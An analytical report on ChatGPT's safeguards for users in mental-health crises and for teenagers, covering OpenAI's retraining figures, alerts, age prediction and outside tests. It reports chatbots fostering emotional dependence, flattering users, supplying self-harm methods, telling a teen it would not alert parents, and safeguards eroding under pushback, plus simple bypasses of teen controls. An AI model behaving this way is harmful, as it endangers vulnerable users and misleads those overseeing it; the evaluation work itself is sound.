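*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the retraining of ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI released in updated form on 3 October 2025. The company wrote detailed guides to three kinds of conversation: those with signs of psychosis or mania, those about suicide or self-harm, and those in which the user seems to depend emotionally on the chatbot. Each guide explains how to recognise such a conversation and describes good and bad replies. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions, and some clinicians wrote ideal replies. OpenAI then trained the model to give the recommended kind of reply more often and used the same guides to measure the results.

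OpenAI published two examples of good replies. In one, a user says they like talking to chatbots more than to real people. ChatGPT answers that it is there to add to what other people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes talking to it easier. In the other, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT says that no aircraft can do that, suggests slow breathing, recommends talking to a doctor or a friend, and adds, "Let's keep talking." Both replies point the user towards other people but also invite another message. A therapist might do the same, because a frightened person may need company until help arrives, but ending the conversation might be better for someone who already spends too long with the chatbot.

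Retraining doesn't depend on users adopting it, but its benefits can disappear when the company replaces the model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1, a later model, had scored lower on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, and that GPT-5.2 improved on those scores. ChatGPT's default model changes several times a year, so OpenAI has to keep testing for the same problems. It has committed to this by adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models.

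### Detecting danger during a chat

Other remedies work only if software detects the danger. OpenAI uses a router that scans conversations as they happen and passes the parts that show acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, even when the user has chosen a different kind of model. OpenAI says reasoning models apply its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. If the router fails to detect the distress, the user stays with the ordinary model.

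Programs called classifiers, which sort text into categories, check ChatGPT's replies and block those that break OpenAI's rules. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI admitted that some harmful replies had got through, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious they were, and that its safeguards could weaken over a long conversation. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then give a dangerous answer many messages later.

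OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which the company introduced in May 2026 for danger that builds up over several chats. When a conversation raises a serious concern, a specially trained model writes a short factual note about it. If the user starts another chat and asks something that looks harmless on its own, ChatGPT can use the note to recognise the danger. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In its own tests, the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes. Users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes, which suggests that this remedy has little effect on user satisfaction.

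The break reminder is much simpler because it depends on elapsed time and doesn't require interpreting what the user is saying. OpenAI's announcements give no figure for how many people stop when they see it.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set "Quiet Hours" when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and can manage settings such as the chatbot's memory. Parents cannot read the conversations, but they may receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. In August 2026 OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders. These features only work if the accounts are linked, and Axios pointed out that it could be hard to persuade teenagers to do that.

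Trusted Contact, which began in May 2026, does something similar for adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person gets an invitation and has a week to accept it.
3. If software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with them and suggests ways to begin.
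4. A small team of trained people reviews the case, usually aiming to finish in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message contains no details of the chat.

The human review should prevent many false alarms, and the warning in step 3 gives users a chance to reach out themselves. But someone has to set up the tool before a crisis, and people with nobody to name can't use it. They may be in particular danger, since OpenAI describes social connection as one of the most important protections against suicide. An hour is a long time in a suicidal crisis, so ChatGPT still directs people to hotlines and emergency services.

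### Why most alerts could be false

Any alert system has to find a few people in danger among many who are not. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In a footnote, it acknowledged that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compared the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

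Suppose a company monitors a million accounts, and 0.15% of the users, or 1,500 people, are at risk. The table compares two detectors, using error rates invented for the example.

| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of at-risk users it catches | 80% | 40% |
| Share of other users it flags by mistake | 1% | 0.05% |
| True alerts | 1,200 | 600 |
| False alerts | about 9,985 | about 499 |
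| At-risk users it misses | 300 | 900 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 11% | 55% |

The sensitive detector wrongly flags only one in 100 of the 998,500 safe users, but that still produces about eight false alerts for every true one. Parents might soon stop taking the alerts seriously. More than half of the strict detector's alerts are correct, but it misses 900 of the 1,500 people at risk. A parent who gets no alert might feel reassured, though the chance that a user without an alert is at risk has fallen only from 0.15% to 0.09%.

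Human review can improve the result. Suppose reviewers check every alert from the sensitive detector and pass on 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones (these rates are also invented). Families would then receive 1,080 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, nearly twice as many true alerts as the strict detector sends, with almost the same accuracy. But reviewers would have to read more than 11,000 cases, which would take over 900 hours at five minutes each. The quality of the alerts therefore depends partly on how much the company will spend on staff.

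Real alerts could be more accurate than this if danger is more common among teenagers with linked accounts than among users in general. They could also be less accurate if teenagers hint at danger in ways that software misclassifies. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many alerts it sends and what share its reviewers and the families consider correct.

### Age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens

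OpenAI can apply stricter ChatGPT settings to teenagers only if it can identify them, and some teenagers lie about their age. In January 2026, it began introducing software that predicts users' ages. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals the software uses, including the age of the account, the times of day when the person is active and their stated age. When the prediction is uncertain, the teenage settings apply. Adults misclassified as teenagers can prove their age to an outside company, Persona, with a selfie or, in some countries, an identity document.

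OpenAI's age-prediction software mistakes minors for adults and adults for minors. It classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which put the number of underage users at about 100 million a week. At that rate, 12 million of them would get the adult version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that other users complained the software had mistaken them for teenagers. OpenAI can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. It shows no advertisements in accounts it moves to the teenage version, according to its *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, so its income may affect the choice.

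That version has been called ChatGPT for Teens since 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explains that it is a set of instructions, classifiers, settings and screen features, not a separate app or model, and that OpenAI switches it on for accounts it believes belong to people aged 13 to 17. The institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, tested it and rated it an unacceptable risk.

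Some remedies are changes to the product itself. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 forbid the model from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. A setting that reduces sensitive content, such as gore and extreme dieting, is on by default, and teenagers can't turn it off.

Other changes leave the decision to the teenager. One reminder suggests a break, and another prompts them to check a picture for private information before uploading it. When someone appears to be taking a shortcut with homework, ChatGPT may suggest Study Mode, which asks questions and gives hints instead of the answer. Teenagers or their parents can also schedule "Study Hours", during which eligible chats start in Study Mode.

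OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) mentions "promising gains in student performance" from an early evaluation of tools like Study Mode, but gives no figures. The independent research it cites supports the general method of having pupils recall and explain material themselves, which tends to help them remember more. Better learning would be a benefit, but it wouldn't show that the safety features work.

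### What other companies have done

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, introduced parental controls in March 2025. That October, after families had blamed it for teenagers' suicides, it announced the more drastic step of ending open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. In the meantime, it limited minors to two hours of chat a day and offered them other activities, such as interactive stories. Removing the feature doesn't rely on a teenager's self-control or a parent's attention, but the company still has to recognise which users are minors. Some minors may also move to another company's companion chatbot, as some OxyContin users moved to other drugs.

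In October 2025, Meta announced controls that would let parents block their teenagers' private chats with its AI characters. In January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters altogether while it prepared a new version, though they could still use its general assistant, Meta AI.

Google and Anthropic have taken opposite approaches to age. Google lets children under 13 use its chatbot, Gemini, through accounts that their parents supervise and can restrict. Anthropic requires users of Claude to be at least 18 and closes any account it finds belongs to a minor. It also runs a classifier that scans chats for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with sources of help. Anthropic gives up less by setting an age limit than a company with many teenage users would, and a minor who gets past the limit is using a product intended for adults.

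### Lessons for schools and teachers

AI companies also pay for education about AI. In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed $23 million to an academy where the American Federation of Teachers, a union, planned to train 400,000 teachers over five years. OpenAI made a course for teachers with Common Sense Education, part of the non-profit whose institute later gave ChatGPT for Teens a poor rating. When OpenAI launched that product, it also announced a partnership with CodeAI, an education organisation, to give pupils and teachers lessons and tools.

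The CodeAI lessons are meant to help teenagers understand how AI works, direct it, question it and create with it. CodeAI's chief executive, Karim Meghji, said pupils should be able to catch AI's mistakes and "know when to stop trusting it". That aim is more critical of the sponsor's product than the tobacco companies' lessons were. But false answers are only one risk, and OpenAI does not mention teaching pupils why a chatbot can be hard to stop using or how its maker earns money when they use it. Lessons that make pupils better at using chatbots may also bring the sponsors more customers.

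OpenAI's announcement contains no evaluation of the lessons, which is understandable because the partnership had only just begun. The tobacco programs show why an evaluation should measure more than the number of teachers trained or pupils reached. A useful trial would offer the course to randomly chosen schools and later compare their pupils with those at other schools on whether they check false answers, how much they depend on chatbots, and whom they turn to when distressed.

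### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

OpenAI's best-known claim is that the October update reduced undesired replies, meaning those that do not fully comply with the company's guides, by 65% to 80%. The company measured the update in three ways.

| Type of conversation | Fewer undesired replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fewer undesired replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated score for complying with the guides, August to October |
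|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The improvements were much smaller in the clinicians' evaluation than in the automated tests. In the automated test for psychosis and mania, failures fell 89%, from 73% to 8%, whereas the clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies. The gap is surprising because the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already judged worse than August's GPT-5. The tests used different conversations, which may explain some of the gap. Clinicians may also object to some replies that comply with OpenAI's guides.

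The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement because of how OpenAI chose the cases. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. If two equally good models each fail independently in 10% of conversations, and a company tests both only on conversations where the first failed, the first will score 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, and the new model probably was better. But a rise from 27% to 92% on such cases doesn't mean that ChatGPT's ordinary replies improved nearly that much, and OpenAI warned that the error rates don't represent average use.

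A language model graded the automated tests, which makes it possible to check thousands of replies. But both the training and the grading followed OpenAI's guides, so a mistake in a guide could make replies worse while raising the score. Similarly, low-tar cigarettes did well in machine tests because their makers knew how the machine worked.

The clinicians provide a partial check on the guides. They reviewed more than 1,800 replies, and any two of them agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. How good that is depends on the share of replies they approved of, which OpenAI didn't publish. If they approved of half, two people would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 71% to 77% would be a moderate result. If they approved of 80%, chance agreement would be 68%, and the result would be poor. Disagreement doesn't necessarily favor the new model, though, because random grading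 errors tend to hide differences between models. The clinicians belonged to OpenAI's own network, and the company did not say whether they knew which model had written each reply.

The figures for real use avoid the problem of artificially hard tests, but they leave out how common undesired replies were to begin with. Without that starting rate, nobody outside the company can tell how large the remaining problem is. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% of them came to 1.2 million people. If, hypothetically, 10% of those people had been getting an undesired reply each week, a 65% reduction would still leave 42,000, while a hypothetical starting rate of 1% would leave 4,200.

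All three measures assess ChatGPT's replies, not what happened to the people who read them. A better reply might lead someone to call a friend, or the person might ignore it. To find out, OpenAI would need an outcome measure, such as users' distress a few weeks later, and a comparison group.

### The newer figures

The results from 2026 are more mixed. In May, OpenAI reported that its work on danger that emerges gradually had improved safe replies in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were in an earlier chat, it reported improvements of 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. The company gave no starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. In October 2025, it had reported reliability of over 95% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. A rate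 that high cannot rise by 50%, so the new test must have been harder or measured something else. OpenAI had warned that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones.

The most informative figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report released with new ChatGPT models in August. In some of its tests, a program simulates a distressed user over a long conversation, adapting to the chatbot's replies to try to get a bad one. The score is the share of the chatbot's replies that follow OpenAI's policies. The report also includes the company's first separate tests for users under 18.

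| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, simulated long chats | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Mental health, simulated long chats | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance, simulated long chats | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm, under-18 test | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Eating disorders, under-18 test | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Emotional reliance, under-18 test | 93.7% | 92.1% |

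In the simulated chats about self-harm, the share of replies that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. If bad replies occurred independently, the share of ten-reply conversations with at least one would rise from 29% to 65%. The real increase is probably smaller, because bad replies tend to cluster in the same conversations. OpenAI called the change statistically significant but released the model because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in tests with live users. It promised to investigate the difference.

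The live test is closer to ordinary use. But dangerous conversations are so rare that it could miss an increase unless it covered a very large number of people, and OpenAI didn't say how many it covered. The company was at least looking for harm, whereas when it tested the flattering HH version in 2025, the live result that counted in that version's favour was how often people came back.

In OpenAI's under-18 tests, the eating disorder score rose from 63.5% to 80.8%, but the company found no statistically significant differences. By an ordinary statistical test, a rise of that size would be significant with more than about 50 independent cases per model, so either OpenAI used a stricter method or it had very few cases. Even at the higher score, nearly one reply in five broke the rules, although OpenAI chose these cases for their difficulty.

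When OpenAI replaced its main voice model in 2026, the self-harm score rose from 0.89 to 0.96, but the emotional reliance score fell from 0.88 to 0.82. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, with the largest gains in the categories for eating disorders and in the one for age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI ran those tests with its protections for minors switched on. It has since published reports on several newer models.

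### The demand for proof

On 14 October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. In a New York Times essay, also published by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, Steven Adler, who had led product safety at the company, challenged him to prove that the problems had been mitigated. Adler thought OpenAI wanted its products to be safe but argued that users deserved more than its word. He called for regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other kinds of safety.

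Adler called the October figures on suicidal planning and psychosis a small step, but objected that OpenAI had published them "without comparison to rates from the past few months", as quoted by Deepfake Watch. He was right that a single figure can't show whether the problem is growing. A series of figures would help, but it wouldn't prove that a remedy worked, since the share of users in distress could also fall if millions of new users signed up for help with spreadsheets. OpenAI's later safety reports don't provide such a series. They give scores for replies to difficult test cases, not counts of users in distress.

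Writing for Georgetown Law (2025), three former federal officials who had worked on consumer protection criticized OpenAI for choosing the categories itself without explaining why it left out others, such as substance abuse, and for not describing in detail how it found problematic conversations. They also questioned whether clinicians in the company's network were independent enough to influence it when their advice conflicted with its interest in revenue. They wanted consistent measures over time, because occasional blog posts with figures the company selected could not show whether harm was declining.

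The critics' point about method is their most serious, because nobody can repeat OpenAI's measurements without its definitions and a sample of the data. They were less fair in suspecting that clinicians had only evaluated finished models. OpenAI had said that some clinicians wrote ideal replies to mental health questions, which suggests they were involved earlier. The company had also said that it started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and because its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression.

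### The company's case

OpenAI published figures that were bound to embarrass it. From the rates it released, The Decoder calculated that about 1.2 million people a week might be showing suicidal tendencies in their chats, and that as many might be emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. No competitor could have forced OpenAI to release those rates, and it could have published the improvements without them. It also reported the decline in its self-harm score in August 2026, though it could have left out the test.

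The prevalence figures may understate how many people are vulnerable. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, mental health professionals told The New York Times that people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population, were among those most at risk from a chatbot that constantly agrees with them. This range and OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% could both be right, because OpenAI counts only users whose chats show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

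OpenAI also studied heavy use with MIT Media Lab before most of the lawsuits against the company. Their *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* summarises the two studies they ran in 2025. In the first, OpenAI's software analysed nearly 40 million interactions without staff reading them. Emotional conversations were rare, and even among the heaviest users of the voice feature, only a small group had many of them. This group was more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend.

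In the second study, MIT ran a four-week randomised trial. The researchers varied features such as voice or text and the kind of conversation, then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. A more engaging voice did not lead to worse results than a neutral voice or text. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness, but with less dependence at moderate levels of use. Non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users.

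Even the trial can't show that heavy use caused worse outcomes, because participants chose how long to use ChatGPT. The studies relied on people's own reports and excluded anyone who said they were under 18. The researchers published them before peer review and warned against generalising from them. Platformer credited OpenAI for publishing research that could reflect badly on its product, and said Meta had done far less of this work since its internal documents leaked in 2021.

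The trial measured the effects of ChatGPT, not a remedy, but OpenAI and MIT could test break reminders the same way. To include teenagers, they would need parents' consent and more safeguards, and they could compare two versions of the reminder so that every participant got one.

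## What have outside tests of AI companies' remedies found?

In outside tests, ChatGPT now rarely gives teenagers dangerous help when they ask for it, but it often fails to direct them to a hotline, a doctor or a parent. In the most thorough test of ChatGPT for Teens, some parental alerts never arrived, and testers bypassed several controls with simple tricks. Other companies' chatbots range from somewhat safer than ChatGPT to far more dangerous. The testers were all pretending to be in danger, so these tests can't show whether fewer real users come to harm.

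### The same prompts before and after the launch

The Youth AI Safety Institute was already testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts when OpenAI announced the teen version on 18 August 2026. Testers then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, according to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). They sent more than 4,000 prompts in all, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September.

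The tests included 390 different prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these should be answered with a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
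| Gave any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The institute's best-known finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the 74% in the third row. But ChatGPT had missed 23% before the launch, and the difference is about six prompts, which could easily be chance. The ten-point fall in the share of replies naming a hotline is harder to attribute to chance, and the change varied widely by topic. For depression, the share fell from 63% to 3%, while for substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. For suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%, although 88% of replies gave some kind of resource both times.

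Repeating the prompts ensured that the second set wasn't harder. But as the institute acknowledged, it can't separate the effect of the teen settings from that of changes to the underlying model. OpenAI released new ChatGPT models in August, and one of them had done worse than its predecessor in the company's own simulated chats about self-harm. The teen settings may therefore have helped while a new model made the replies worse. The accounts also had some protections for minors before August, so the comparison measures only what the launch added, not the combined effect of all OpenAI's teen protections.

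OpenAI disputed the finding on referrals. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reported the company's claim that its larger-scale data showed more hotline resources appearing for users under 18 during the same period. Data from real use could be much better evidence than 201 scripted prompts. But the number of times hotlines appear can rise because more teenagers use ChatGPT when school starts, or because ChatGPT offers hotlines to people who don't need them. In the institute's test, ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which warranted one. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would have to publish the share of dangerous conversations in which a hotline appeared.

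The institute also set a 95% threshold for five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell below it on three: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis or mania. The institute chose that figure itself, and a chatbot could reach it by attaching a hotline to every reply, which might teach teenagers to ignore hotlines. Even so, about one in eight replies to the most serious prompts about suicide and self-harm offered no outside resource.

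Other protections worked. ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual role-play prompt before and after the launch, and it generally did not provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food. Clinicians judged many of its crisis replies sound, and some were better than in July. When a tester posed as a 13-year-old with an eating disorder, ChatGPT refused to name a minimum number of calories, recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly told her to speak to her mother and see a doctor.

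The replies also became about half as long but harder to read, going from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level. Before the launch, virtually every reply to the 201 prompts included a follow-up question, often to check whether the teenager was safe at that moment. Afterwards, only 13% did. A clinician would ask such questions in a crisis, though cutting them might be a reasonable way to avoid prolonging ordinary chats.

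ChatGPT still encouraged teenagers to keep talking to it. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to it too much, it gave the same reply before and after the launch: "You don't have to stop talking to me." In a long conversation about disordered eating, the app asked the tester to rate it on the App Store.

### Would a parent get an alert?

In a separate test, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. The testers posed as four teenagers: one was suicidal, one was harming herself and two had eating disorders. Their chats lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit about these problems from the first few exchanges. No parent's account received an alert.

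Alerts did arrive on two accounts that testers had used for weeks in the main test. Before the launch, testers used one account to send 990 prompts, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource. It produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, they used another account to send 450 prompts, 251 of which warranted a resource. It produced two alerts, both within an hour.

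The headline of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes the system look worse than the article's own account does. A parent needs an alert for each crisis, not for each prompt. One alert concerned suicide and self-harm and the other disordered eating, so a parent would have learned of both dangers. The eating disorder alert arrived on 11 September, the day after OpenAI switched on alerts of that kind. A fairer objection is that neither alert gave the time of the conversation or was repeated as the chats continued.

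The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more worrying, but OpenAI's spokesman told NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that the testers "didn't wait long enough to activate the linked accounts". A representative told Tech Times UK that the delay occurs only once, while OpenAI confirms the parent's identity to avoid connecting a child to the wrong adult. After that, the company has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour.

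The institute learned of this delay of about three hours only when OpenAI reviewed the institute's draft. OpenAI then added the requirement to its help pages. The testers checked their records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Fowler (2026), writing for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe*, says that alerts also failed "well beyond that window".

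Even a few accounts that had been linked for long enough would be informative. With five accounts, if the system caught 90% of such conversations and each test were independent, the chance of five misses in a row would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Five misses would therefore be strong evidence against a reliable system, but at the usual 95% confidence level they would still be compatible with one that catches up to about 45% of such conversations. The dates of the chats also matter, because eating disorder alerts began on 10 September and earlier chats could not have produced one.

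In ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI's statement was more cautious than its spokesman's, saying that the bulk of the testing "may have" ended before the controls were active. OpenAI could settle this by working out with the institute when alerts became active on each account. Even if the delay explains every missed alert, parents had no way of knowing that a newly linked account was unprotected for several hours. Some parents will link accounts on the day they become worried.

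The institute's evidence does not establish its inference that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a single conversation is. The accounts that produced alerts had a long history of such conversations, but they had also been linked for weeks, so OpenAI's explanation also fits the results. The institute suggested that a teenager who had used ChatGPT for months of homework and then disclosed a crisis might be no better protected than a new user. Testing such an account would help distinguish the two explanations.

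A high threshold for alerts is defensible because most alerts from a more sensitive system could be false, but that justifies missing a vague hint more than it justifies missing an hour of explicit talk about suicide. The institute had also tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, where similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. Greater sensitivity is easier to justify in those apps, since their users are probably more likely to be in danger. On one linked account with alerts switched on, ChatGPT told the tester that it wouldn't contact their parents. A teenager who believes that may speak more openly, and feel betrayed if an alert follows.

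### Ways around the teen settings

All these protections depend on OpenAI knowing that the user is a teenager. Testers registered several accounts with an age of 19, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about middle-school homework, puberty and needing lifts from their parents. They also said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched the accounts to the teen version.

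OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks. In the meantime, it said, such users get some added protection, though less than in the teen version. The test lasted only seven days, so it can't show that the accounts would never have switched. But two weeks is a long time to leave a child in the wrong version after they have stated their age. OpenAI has a reason not to trust a single statement, because an adult may write as a 13-year-old in a story or a joke, but it could apply the full teen settings while it waits for more evidence.

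Study Mode was even easier to leave. During Study Hours a parent had set, 43% of replies to a 13-year-old's homework requests included a button offering to show the answer. The teenager could also delete the "@study" label that ChatGPT added to each message, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. When Study Mode was off, a reminder about it appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments, compared with about 80% of them before the launch. The Star's *Why my conversations with 'ChatGPT for Teens' made me very worried* (2026) also found, in a separate trial, that the product still did the user's homework.

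OpenAI confirmed to Fried that teenagers can leave Study Mode during Study Hours by design. The company consulted education experts and teenagers, and chose a flexible setting over a lock. This is reasonable for a study aid, since a pupil may need a quick answer to check finished work, but it will disappoint parents who expect a restriction rather than a default.

FOSI's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, an evaluation that used a simulated teenager's account, found that Quiet Hours locked the app, but a teenager could get around the lock by changing the device's time zone. Break reminders appeared twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, each time in a single chat of more than 150 messages. Testers saw none when they spread almost 400 prompts over several chats in three-hour sessions. Time spent in one chat apparently triggered the reminders, although the announced rule was 90 minutes of use within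 three hours. The evaluation also found gaps in age checks and delays in enforcement.

### Has ChatGPT become safer?

ChatGPT has probably become safer in answering explicit requests about suicide and self-harm, though the improvement has not been steady. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, reports that 44% of ChatGPT's replies to that character were harmful and that some gave toxic doses of common medicines. OpenAI responded, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*, that conversations can begin harmlessly and shift into sensitive territory, and that its work was continuing. The 2026 testers found that ChatGPT generally refused such requests, but they used different prompts, so the two results don't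 show how much it improved.

Campaigners made a more direct comparison that autumn by giving the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Booth (2025), in *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*, reported 63 harmful replies from GPT-5 and 52 from the older model. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that GPT-5 was safer on these prompts. Twelve days later, OpenAI announced that its October update had cut undesired replies by 65% to 80%. Both results could be right if the campaigners tested the August version, because OpenAI measured its reduction against that version.

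Psychologists at King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK then tested the free version of ChatGPT. It still gave troubling and sometimes dangerous advice, according to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* (2025), which drew on The Guardian's reporting. Examples of bad advice can't disprove OpenAI's claim that it reduced bad replies by 65% to 80%, because a reduction of that size would still leave 20% to 35% of them.

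*Beyond Simulations* (2026) provides better evidence of how quickly the results can change. It tested how often several versions of the model produced harmful content in response to the same prompts. For suicide and self-harm, the rate was 12% for GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. For eating disorders, the rates were 18%, 58% and 54%. The study focuses on Ash, a mental health app that did far better than all three, but its comparison of the GPT versions doesn't depend on Ash. The self-harm results also fit OpenAI's own reports on the two later versions.

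Common Sense Media's ratings are a poor guide to progress. It rated ChatGPT a moderate risk for teenagers earlier in 2025, a high risk that October and an unacceptable risk in 2026. Yet its *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (November 2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had all improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. Common Sense Media had added more demanding tests by 2026, and it warned against reading the ratings as a measure of change in the product.

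### How the companies compare

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), the largest comparison of chatbots for teenagers, ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. Clinicians wrote 106 situations, and a language model played the teenager. When a conversation reached an important point, such as an offer of help, the researchers copied it and gave the teenager a different response in each copy, such as accepting the help in one and declining it in another. Because everything earlier was identical, any consistent difference in the chatbot's behaviour came from the teenager's response.

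The researchers also tested a simple remedy by running every conversation with and without an instruction that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. The instruction cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. It evidently changed the chatbots' manner more than their ability to notice danger. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, and to self-harm close to 75% of the time, in conversations where these came up.

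The safeguards weakened when the teenager pushed back against a refusal. Without the instruction, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, and more than 80% of the chatbots got worse. Tests with only one question and one answer would miss this.

Mock and colleagues reached the models through the programming interfaces that companies offer to software developers. This let them run thousands of matched conversations, but left out whatever a company adds in its own app, such as parental alerts. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the public versions of six products. In 960 conversations, a language model played people of different ages in Singapore who were thinking about suicide or planning it. Another model counted harmful behaviours in the replies, such as encouraging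 the user's plans or taking the place of professional care.

| Product | Average number of harmful behaviours per 20-turn conversation |
|---|---|
| Character.AI and Replika (companion apps) | 12.0 to 17.4 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 1.4 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell between the two groups. Nearly half the conversations with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 contained at least one harmful behaviour, but these were mostly isolated. The companion apps became more dangerous when the user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, and more often glorified suicide or supplied methods. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors therefore looks more valuable than another warning, provided its age checks work.

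The gap between the best and worst products is too large for small grading errors to explain. The grader was an OpenAI model, which might have favoured OpenAI's product, but it scored Claude slightly better. Six experts approved most of the definitions it used, but their approval doesn't show that it applied them correctly.

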